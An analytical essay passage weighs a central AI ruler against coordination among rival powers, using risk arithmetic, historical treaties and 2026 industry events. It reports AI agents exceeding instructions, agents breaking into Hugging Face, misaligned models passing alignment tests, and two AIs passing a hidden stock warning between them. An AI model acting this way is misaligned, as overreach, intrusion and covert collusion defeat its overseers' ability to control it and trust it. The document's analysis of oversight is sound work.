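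Most of these agents seem to have been overdoing an assigned task, with no sign that they were trying to rule anyone, and people could shut them down. An AI strong enough to police great powers would be much harder to stop, so a rate of overreach that is only embarrassing today would be intolerable in a Gardener.

The way companies now build AI makes such faults harder to catch. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that laboratories are handing research, review and some decisions to their own agents. They calculate from Anthropic's figures that people review at most about one in a million transcripts from the company's agents. They add that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned.

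Their main fear is a "misalignment cycle", in which faulty AIs build faulty successors. Suppose each generation had a 5% chance of acquiring a fault that everyone missed and all later generations inherited. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 40%. A superintelligence would probably follow many generations of AIs that each helped build the next, so the people who designed the first generation might know little about its goals.

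### Rot without rivals

Even an incorruptible AI with good goals might get worse over the centuries. Hanson made this objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in a reply to Alexander. He accepts that cooperation and competition nest inside each other, as when colleagues cooperate in a firm that competes with other firms. But he is concerned with the outermost layer, where he worries, much as Bostrom does, that a world government has no neighbours to correct it.

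Hanson writes that "competition at the largest scales has so far been our only robust solution" to rot and suicide. He doesn't explain what he means by suicide, but he mentions anti-natalists, who think life does more harm than good and want it to end. If one country adopted their view, the rest of humanity would carry on, but a world government that adopted it might end everything. He also suspects that a central ruler would stop people from settling places too distant to control easily.

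Hanson also thinks Alexander is too gloomy about competition. It has governed life for four billion years, and he judges that the lives of creatures with brains have been worth living on average. He can accept that his descendants will have different values. He wouldn't find it terrible if people came to communicate mostly by text and lost interest in music. He recommends escaping bad equilibria by testing promising ideas in small trials that others can copy. He might gamble on an AI ruler if every alternative were nearly worthless, but he doesn't believe they are.

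The long record of competition supports Hanson less than it seems to. Nobody knows whether most animals' lives have been worth living, and until recently no competitor could destroy all the others. Alexander fears that technology will remove the limits that kept competition tolerable, and a record from before that change can't settle whether he is right. A reader of the post also objected that Alexander is criticizing the trap, not competition itself, since a government can ban pollution while firms go on competing. The correction is fair, but Hanson could still ask what would keep that government in good order if it ruled the world.

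At the largest scale, competition has often replaced rotten systems with healthier ones through collapse or conquest. A war of conquest fought with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases could be the catastrophe a singleton is supposed to prevent. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a permanent ruler. A global authority that lasted fifty years might get the world through a dangerous period before much rot set in, though somebody would have to make it step down.

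### Whether one mind would stay one mind

Hanson doesn't explain why a machine would rot, but a December 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium offers a reason. It argues that the first superintelligence would lose both its goals and its unity, even if engineers gave it exactly the right goals.

According to the essay, goals decay because the world they describe changes. Americans value liberty, but the concept was clearer in the eighteenth century than it is now, partly because pursuing it changed the country. A superintelligence would transform the world much faster, and might soon face cases where nobody could say what counted as a person. People cope by letting their values drift, but an AI that did the same could no longer guarantee anyone's values.

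The essay argues that a large system can't stay unified because it needs specialised parts. Military branches, intelligence agencies and industries come into conflict even when they share a final goal, because each needs resources. Some disagreements also can't be settled by theory alone. To find out which of two technologies is better, an AI might have to build both on a large scale, and the two programmes would then compete for space and materials. An outside threat makes factions cooperate, but a singleton faces none. The essay concludes that "taking over the world is fatal" to the conqueror's coherence.

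Yudkowsky's institute also spent years trying to design an AI that would provably keep its goals and cooperate with its own copies. The essay attributes the failure of that work to long-known limits in mathematical logic. One is Löb's theorem. Suppose an AI wants to build a successor that acts only on what the successor can prove. To approve this successor with certainty, the AI must accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If both reason by the same rules, the AI would be vouching for its own proofs. Löb's theorem says that a consistent system can prove "if the system can prove this, it is true" only for statements it can already prove, so the AI can't vouch for its successor in general.

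This rules out complete certainty, but engineers never have that. If each handover had a one in 100 million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand handovers would be about one in 100,000.

Löb's theorem supports the possibility of cooperation between copies of an AI. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. It can be proved that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that any statement with this property is provable, so with enough time to search, both programs find the proof and cooperate. Real AI systems are far messier than these programs, but the example shows that conflict between copies isn't logically inevitable.

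A defender of the Gardener can add that the essay's examples of disunity are minds and states that nobody designed to be unified. Generals have separate brains, careers and families, while copies of one program could share their goals and memories and would not need careers. An AI made of such copies could build two rival technologies and close down the worse one, provided the part running it had no stake in its survival.

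Designers would have to work to achieve this kind of unity, since identical copies don't always cooperate. In the donor game that Labenz described, copies of Claude cooperated and copies of other models didn't. If engineers trained each part of an AI to meet its own target, the parts might compete as departments in a civil service do. The design would also have to withstand the selection among parts that Landry describes.

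If the essay is right, its conclusion is bad news for Game B. It predicts that superhuman AIs will live under "the law of the jungle" in a future that may have no place for natural humanity. The author trusts that the process that created people is good, and admits that this is a matter of faith. The essay also fits poorly with Hanson's objection. If a ruling AI split into factions, the competition that Hanson regards as the cure for rot would return, but as a struggle between superintelligences with people caught in the middle.

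### Comparing the yearly risks

Suppose a central AI has a combined 1% yearly risk of going irreversibly wrong through seizure, bad goals or decay, which comes to 63% over a century. Suppose also that a world of rivals without such an AI has a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, or 87% over a century. The AI is then the better choice unless its failure would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as a catastrophe.

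The comparison favors the AI because it assumes the AI starts with good goals and prevents every other disaster. The table relaxes those assumptions.

| Arrangement | Chance of irreversible disaster within a century |
|---|---|
| Rivals, with a 2% risk each year | 87% |
| Central AI, with a 1% risk each year | 63% |
| The same AI, with a 30% chance that its goals are bad from the start | 74% |
| The same AI with good goals at the start, but preventing only half of the rivals' catastrophes | 87% |
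| The same AI with both weaknesses | 91% |

An AI that halved the risk of catastrophe would therefore be no better than no AI at all if it brought a 1% yearly risk of its own.

The risk of bad starting goals comes when someone switches the AI on, so delay can be worthwhile even for people who want a Gardener. Suppose that risk is 50% today, and the world could instead wait ten years at the usual 2% risk a year. If research cut the risk of bad starting goals to 10% by then, the chance of getting through the century would rise from 18% to 30%. Waiting improves the odds as long as research brings that risk below about 45%. But everyone has to wait, or a less careful group may switch on its own AI first.

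Nobody has measured any of these rates. People would have to watch a central AI run for about 300 years without going wrong to be 95% confident that its yearly risk was below 1%. There is some historical evidence about the risk from rivals. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% every year since 1945, the world would have had only about a 20% chance of avoiding one until now. The fact that it has avoided one is mild evidence for a lower rate, but it is little guide to the risk from weapons that nobody has built yet.

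### Evidence that would move each side

Nobody can observe these risks directly, so better evidence would have to come from testing each way a central AI could fail. To test for secret loyalties, one team could plant them in an AI and another could try to find them. If the second team kept finding them even when the first knew its methods, critics of central power should soften their objections. Supporters should worry if the loyalties stayed hidden, because a real usurper would have more money and time than the team that planted them.

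The most useful measure of overreach is how often models exceed clear instructions as they become more capable. This rate rose in the British simulations in 2026, but they covered only three models. If the rate fell over several generations, in real work as well as in tests, Schmachtenberger's side would lose some of its best recent evidence.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives early evidence on whether tests predict real behaviour. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the company's researchers. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores helped somewhat in comparing models. But OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Tests would be even weaker evidence of how an AI would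 rule the world, because ruling would differ from any test more than the next generation's work differs from this one's.

Incident counts would also help if outsiders could compare them. In September, OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour under a voluntary scheme, starting with six reports, as its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose such cases sporadically and by their own measures, so a rise in reports could mean more misbehaviour or more honesty. OpenAI has since promised deep access to its models and records to four outside groups, including Apollo Research, where Pistillo works.

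Researchers could test for rot by running large organisations of AI agents for long periods without any rival and checking whether they still did their original job. Agents work quickly, so a few months might cover decades of a human institution's work. Stable results would weaken both Hanson's and Palladium's arguments, but the researchers could still switch the agents off, whereas nobody could switch off a singleton.

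The 2% yearly risk without a central AI is the figure people could do most to change. It would fall if rival states and companies found ways to restrain one another, and the lower it falls, the less risk anyone should accept from a Gardener.

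## Could rivals coordinate without one?

If rivals can restrain one another, nobody has to gamble on a central AI. Schmachtenberger thinks they can, though he says the outlook isn't good. Alexander assumed in his essay that they couldn't. Since then, several people have written plans for coordination without a single ruler, and a few cases in which people escaped real traps show what such plans need.

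### The third attractor

In his 2023 conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger defined the third attractor mainly by what it excludes, which is both a central AI that runs the world and AI that serves markets. He regards markets and democracies as systems of collective intelligence, which let many people reach decisions that none of them could reach alone. He wants a new system, wiser than either, that would coordinate the world well enough to prevent global catastrophes and have enough checks and balances that nobody could seize it from the centre.

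He thinks this is possible because new tools have made new kinds of society possible before. Democracy needed the printing press, and modern banking needs computers. He says nobody founding a democracy today would build it as the Americans did in 1776. The founders would ask whether people should vote from home, and whether voting was even the right method. He also points to digital identity, which could stop one person from posing as thousands, and to cryptographic records of where information came from, which would let readers check that nobody had altered a document. Another tool he names is AI that aggregates data, which could sort millions of comments into a few positions for people to debate. He also thinks wisdom comes more easily to small groups whose members know one another well, and he hopes AI could help carry some of it into larger institutions.

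These tools would help people find out what others want and whom to believe, but none would stop a laboratory or government that had decided to race. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that he was describing what people need to enact, not how to enact it, which he called "a real, real tricky thing".

The Collective Intelligence Project has similar aims and leaves the same gap. Its *CIP Whitepaper* (2026) describes three bad ways to handle powerful technology. Capitalist acceleration gives up safety, authoritarian technocracy gives up participation, and shared stagnation gives up progress. The first two closely match Schmachtenberger's catastrophe and dystopia. The project proposes research into better ways of combining the conflicting values of overlapping groups, and into new institutions for technology.

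The most concrete working model comes from the Consilience Project, a publication whose strategy Schmachtenberger helps to set. According to *About the Project*, its parent institute wants a global civilisation that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia. The project's essay on Taiwan describes how Taiwanese programmers, unhappy with the government's websites, began building their own in 2012. One of them, Audrey Tang, joined the activists who occupied parliament in 2014 over a trade deal with China. The government hired Tang as a consultant the next year and later as digital minister. Citizens can now discuss laws online while officials are still drafting them.

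A Taiwanese health official noticed an early warning about COVID-19 on a popular message board. Volunteers built live infection maps while the state ran quarantines and tracked phones, and Taiwan recorded seven COVID deaths in 2020. This is good evidence that digital tools can help a government and its citizens work together. But Taiwan's government can force people to stay at home, while the United States and China have no authority above them that could compel them in a similar way.

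The essay also suggests that fear of invasion may have produced much of the trust between the Taiwanese state and its people. If so, the whole world could copy Taiwan only if it had a common enemy. *The Coalition* (2025), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute MIRI, proposes that superintelligence could be that enemy, and cites former enemies who formed defensive alliances against an urgent threat. This would work only once governments feared superintelligence more than they feared each other.

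### Who would impose the penalty

Schmachtenberger's history of the plough is the best argument against his proposal. The peoples who refused to beat oxen may have been wiser, but they lost to peoples who were willing to. A wise system that covered nine tenths of the world could lose to the remaining tenth in the same way. He told Wheal that the world needs deterrents as well as incentives, but he doesn't say in his account of the third attractor who would wield the deterrents.

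Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that everyone wants but nobody wants to pay for. It favours spreading power widely, because people with different aims can then bargain. But it warns that if there were millions of independent states and no way to compel contributions, each would leave the paying to others. Its solution is taxation, which requires an authority to collect it.

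Rivals can sometimes punish cheating themselves. Suppose the two laboratories play their game repeatedly, and each slows down until the other races, then races forever. A lab that breaks the truce gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. Neither lab gains by cheating if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. If cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, the chance must be at least 79%, or 93% if it goes unnoticed for ten.

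A truce can hold without an outside enforcer if the rivals are likely to keep dealing with each other and cheating is soon discovered. It fails if one successful act of cheating ends the contest, as building the first superintelligence might. The other side would then have to punish the cheater before it finished. Some strategists argue that great powers already deter one another in this way, because each could sabotage or bomb the other's data centres. The rivals would impose the penalty themselves, but a false alarm could start a war.

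An arrangement of this kind that reliably stopped all cheating would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even with no ruler and no AI. Schmachtenberger asks for global coordination that works, so his third attractor would probably qualify too. The two sides would then agree that the world needs a singleton but disagree about how to divide power within it.

### Civilisation as an existing superintelligence

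The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, argues in *Welcome New Players* that civilisation is already the superintelligence the world needs, since it combines the abilities of people and institutions to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. The institute also considers civilisation roughly aligned with people, because those who cooperate voluntarily each expect to gain by their own standards. Schmachtenberger similarly compares the global market to a superintelligence, but thinks it serves narrow goals and ruins what it doesn't measure.

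The institute wants to bring AIs into this system as new participants. Its model is a secure computer, where many specialised programs each have only the permissions they need and a small core passes requests between them. It sees the same principle in the American constitution, which gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another. That made government slower, but the institute thinks the delay is worth it. The framers aimed to avoid tyranny rather than to produce the best possible government, and the institute would set the same modest aim for AI.

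It also adds a danger to the case against a Gardener. A country that believed another was about to build an AI able to conquer the world would have a reason to strike first, even if such an AI were impossible. Because this risk begins before anyone switches the machine on, giving the machine good values wouldn't remove it.

Foresight is less convincing on multipolar traps. Voluntary exchange protects the people who take part in it, but a laboratory and its customers can both gain from a model that makes everyone else less safe. The American constitution also relied on a government that could compel obedience, and it took a civil war to settle whether states could leave. Checks between AIs might also fail in a new way. Foresight describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it wasn't allowed to disclose. When asked whether to buy the shares, it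 talked about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the hidden warning. If the AIs that are meant to watch one another can do this, people may not notice when they start to collude.

### A coalition of democracies

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill, a researcher at Forethought, sketches a joint project to build AGI, by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He models the project on Intelsat, the international body that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of frontier AI outside the project.

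Other countries that stopped such training would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The penalty is exclusion, as in Hall's network of churches, but it would be much more severe. The founders would include the Netherlands, which produces the machines used to make the most advanced chips, and three other countries that MacAskill considers essential to the chip supply chain.

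MacAskill wants several countries involved because, as he told Wiblin (2026) in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together. The voting rules only partly reflect this. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so the United States would need nearly all of their votes unless other members supported it.

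The other founders would have two further protections. Each government could shut down the project's data centres with a kill switch. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the AI and give each founder part of it, so that nobody could run a copy without the consent of two thirds of them. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, and a kill switch is no use if the host country can disconnect it.

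This proposal is less decentralised than it sounds, because MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI and eventually to build superintelligence. He says the membership is unjust to most of humanity, and that excluding China from the founders could lead to racing or war, which is what Foresight fears. He would let China join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make that easier. He tentatively considers this the best feasible option, mainly because the likely alternative is an American project with no foreign checks.

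MacAskill wants the coalition to settle how decisions about the future are made, rather than the decisions themselves. He told Wiblin that people should aim for "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something good, and compared this with the convention that drafted the American constitution. This is close to what Schmachtenberger wants, except that MacAskill says who would own the data centres.

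### Plan A

The scenario in *AI 2027* ended badly, and in July 2026 the same forecasters published one they would prefer. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the plan's four principles. The countries gain time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. Companies publish how they train their systems. Access to AI spreads widely, so that no company or president controls the best systems alone. Progress stays reversible.

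Computing power keeps growing during the truce, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as many chips and go faster than before. To prevent this, the two governments agree that data centres built after the deal will be destroyed if it fails. This is also the penalty for cheating, since a government that cheated would lose most of its new machines and face a rival that was racing again. Each government regulates its own companies and can check on the other's, so the deal needs no global regulator.

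Checking compliance depends on finding the chips. Alexander, who helped write some of the scenario, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Most existing chips are in buildings that use as much power as a city, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. The forecasters think that each side could locate 98.5% of the other's chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead.

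That last estimate depends on how fast software improves. If better methods let the same chips do three times as much every year, in under four years the hidden 1.5% could match what all the declared chips can do today. If they let the chips do 1.5 times as much every year, it would take about ten years. A commenter on *AI 2040* feared that somebody would discover a method so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Both governments could then cheat in secret. Plan A tries to slow improvements in methods, but it also requires companies to publish their methods, and a secret project could read them.

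Others doubt that the inspections would be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install purpose-built monitoring devices and set up a shared data centre, trusted by both sides, to check computations without exposing secrets. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the forecasters themselves say essential parts of the system don't exist and some of the core work is late or hasn't begun. Yet their scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Cost is a much smaller obstacle. Kokotajlo's team expects the system to add at most 1% to the price of a new data centre.

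The deal also has to last, and Alexander warns that treaties between rivals often don't. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, twelve years after it took effect, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If Plan A began in 2029 and had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of reaching 2040. At 10% a year, the chance would be 31%.

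Alexander expects the truce to wear out, so he wants the countries to use it to solve alignment. Once they were very sure of their AIs, perhaps around 2040, the countries would give the AIs final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Presidents would still run their countries, but an AI would refuse an order to launch missiles for no reason. Plan A is a route to a more limited Gardener, involving several countries and about ten years of testing first. Schmachtenberger's questions about capture would arise again at the handover, but people would then have much better evidence for answering them.

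Kokotajlo gives something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and thinks that even if it did, there would be a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Traps that people have escaped

Theory suggests that rivals can restrain themselves when they expect to meet again and can catch cheats quickly. The clearest evidence comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such resources unless they were taken over by the state or divided into private property. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed them for centuries without either.

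In 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine. The rule worked because neighbours could count cows, winter hay set a natural limit, and the official had a reason to catch offenders. Ostrom found similar features in other successful groups, which had clear membership, helped to write their own rules, watched one another and raised penalties gradually for repeat offenders. She also described groups that failed, often because they lacked several of these features.

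The few companies and two governments that lead in AI form a much smaller group than a village. But Ostrom deliberately studied communities of 50 to 15,000 people, each within one country, who depended heavily on a shared resource and expected their children to depend on it too. A villager who overgrazed one summer gained a little milk and met the same neighbours the next year.

States coordinated successfully under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Two dozen countries signed, promising to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, and later amendments banned these chemicals. Almost every country has since joined, and about 99% of production has ended. The treaty banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1991 a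 fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

The trade ban made joining attractive, but the United States needed less persuading. Its environmental agency estimated that cutting the chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it over $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma. The largest producer, DuPont, could also sell the replacements. The treaty survived cheating too. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. Scientists could detect the chemical in the air, so nobody had to rely on official reports.

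Nuclear arms limits are the closest political parallel to AI. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mainly because of cuts by the United States and Russia. The two sides signed their first limits in 1972, when satellites could already count missile silos, and added inspections on the ground in the late 1980s. They could agree to these treaties without trusting each other because neither had to be certain of catching every violation. A few hidden warheads wouldn't have let either side win a war.

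Without inspections, a country can break an agreement without being caught. The convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet leaders apparently expected to escape detection, and they did for years.

| Trap | How rivals could catch a cheat | What a cheat stood to lose | What one hidden cheat could do |
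|---|---|---|---|
| Village pasture | Count the cows | Fines and neighbours' goodwill | Eat some extra grass |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Sample the air | Trade with members | Delay the recovery |
| Nuclear warheads | Satellites and inspectors | The other side's restraint | Shift the balance slightly |
| Biological weapons | No inspections | Very little | Start an epidemic |
| Frontier AI | Track chips and inspect data centres, if countries build the system | Nothing yet agreed | Possibly win outright |

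AI resembles the nuclear case in that a few makers control the essential hardware and two powers matter most, but as in the biological case, much of the dangerous work is easy to hide once the hardware is in place. The last column describes the worst problem for coordination, because it removes the repeated game that the village and the treaties relied on.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that coordination may be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons because an AI might turn on its owner or make it possible for a president to become a dictator at home. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to do the first and couldn't do the second. Each government therefore has reasons to hold back whatever its rival does, just as the United States had reasons to protect the ozone layer whatever other countries did. If leaders came to believe this, they would see much less to gain from racing. He thinks the alliance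 between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War is a better comparison than a treaty. The two had been near enemies, but their staffs planned together constantly, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the American atomic bomb project.

### What rivals did in 2026

The year 2026 is a first test of how AI companies and governments behave when they say they are frightened, and it began badly. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. In February, it withdrew that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. For one company, this is a reasonable precaution against losing to a more careless competitor. But if every company followed the same rule, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when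 a pause matters most.

Companies did pause later in the year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September and abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

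However, the companies that paused were ones whose own systems had misbehaved. Each pause lasted weeks and did not bind rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week that OpenAI's later pause became public, and OpenAI released the replacement for its cancelled model in November. A company can pause like this without solving the trap, since pausing also protects it from lawsuits and embarrassment.

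Amodei asked for more on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, two months after a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the first step, that Altman promised OpenAI would match it, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Two rivals quickly agreed on a step that each could take alone with little sacrifice. The second step is harder, because a company gains nothing by slowing down unless the others do too.

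A government could have supplied the missing penalty. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'*, described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding. He also vowed that week never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules earlier in the month, so at least one competitor wanted an enforcer and didn't get one. By Ostrom's standards, the accord has monitors but no graduated penalties. A company that broke it would lose some reputation and perhaps the goodwill of the White House.

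Progress between countries was slower but more significant. Four days before the accord, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. In its statement, China used a plainer name for the talks. Unofficial contacts had prepared the two countries for these talks. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, had held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. Neither the accord nor the channel limits how capable an AI may become.

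The Cold War gives a rough idea of how long the rest might take. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later. On that schedule, the first limits on AI would come in 2035, but Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

Yet the same two governments, together with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere within two months of setting up the hotline. They could agree quickly because each could detect the other's tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, and didn't agree to ban those for another 33 years. For the same reason, rules on large data centres might be easier to agree on than rules on research methods.
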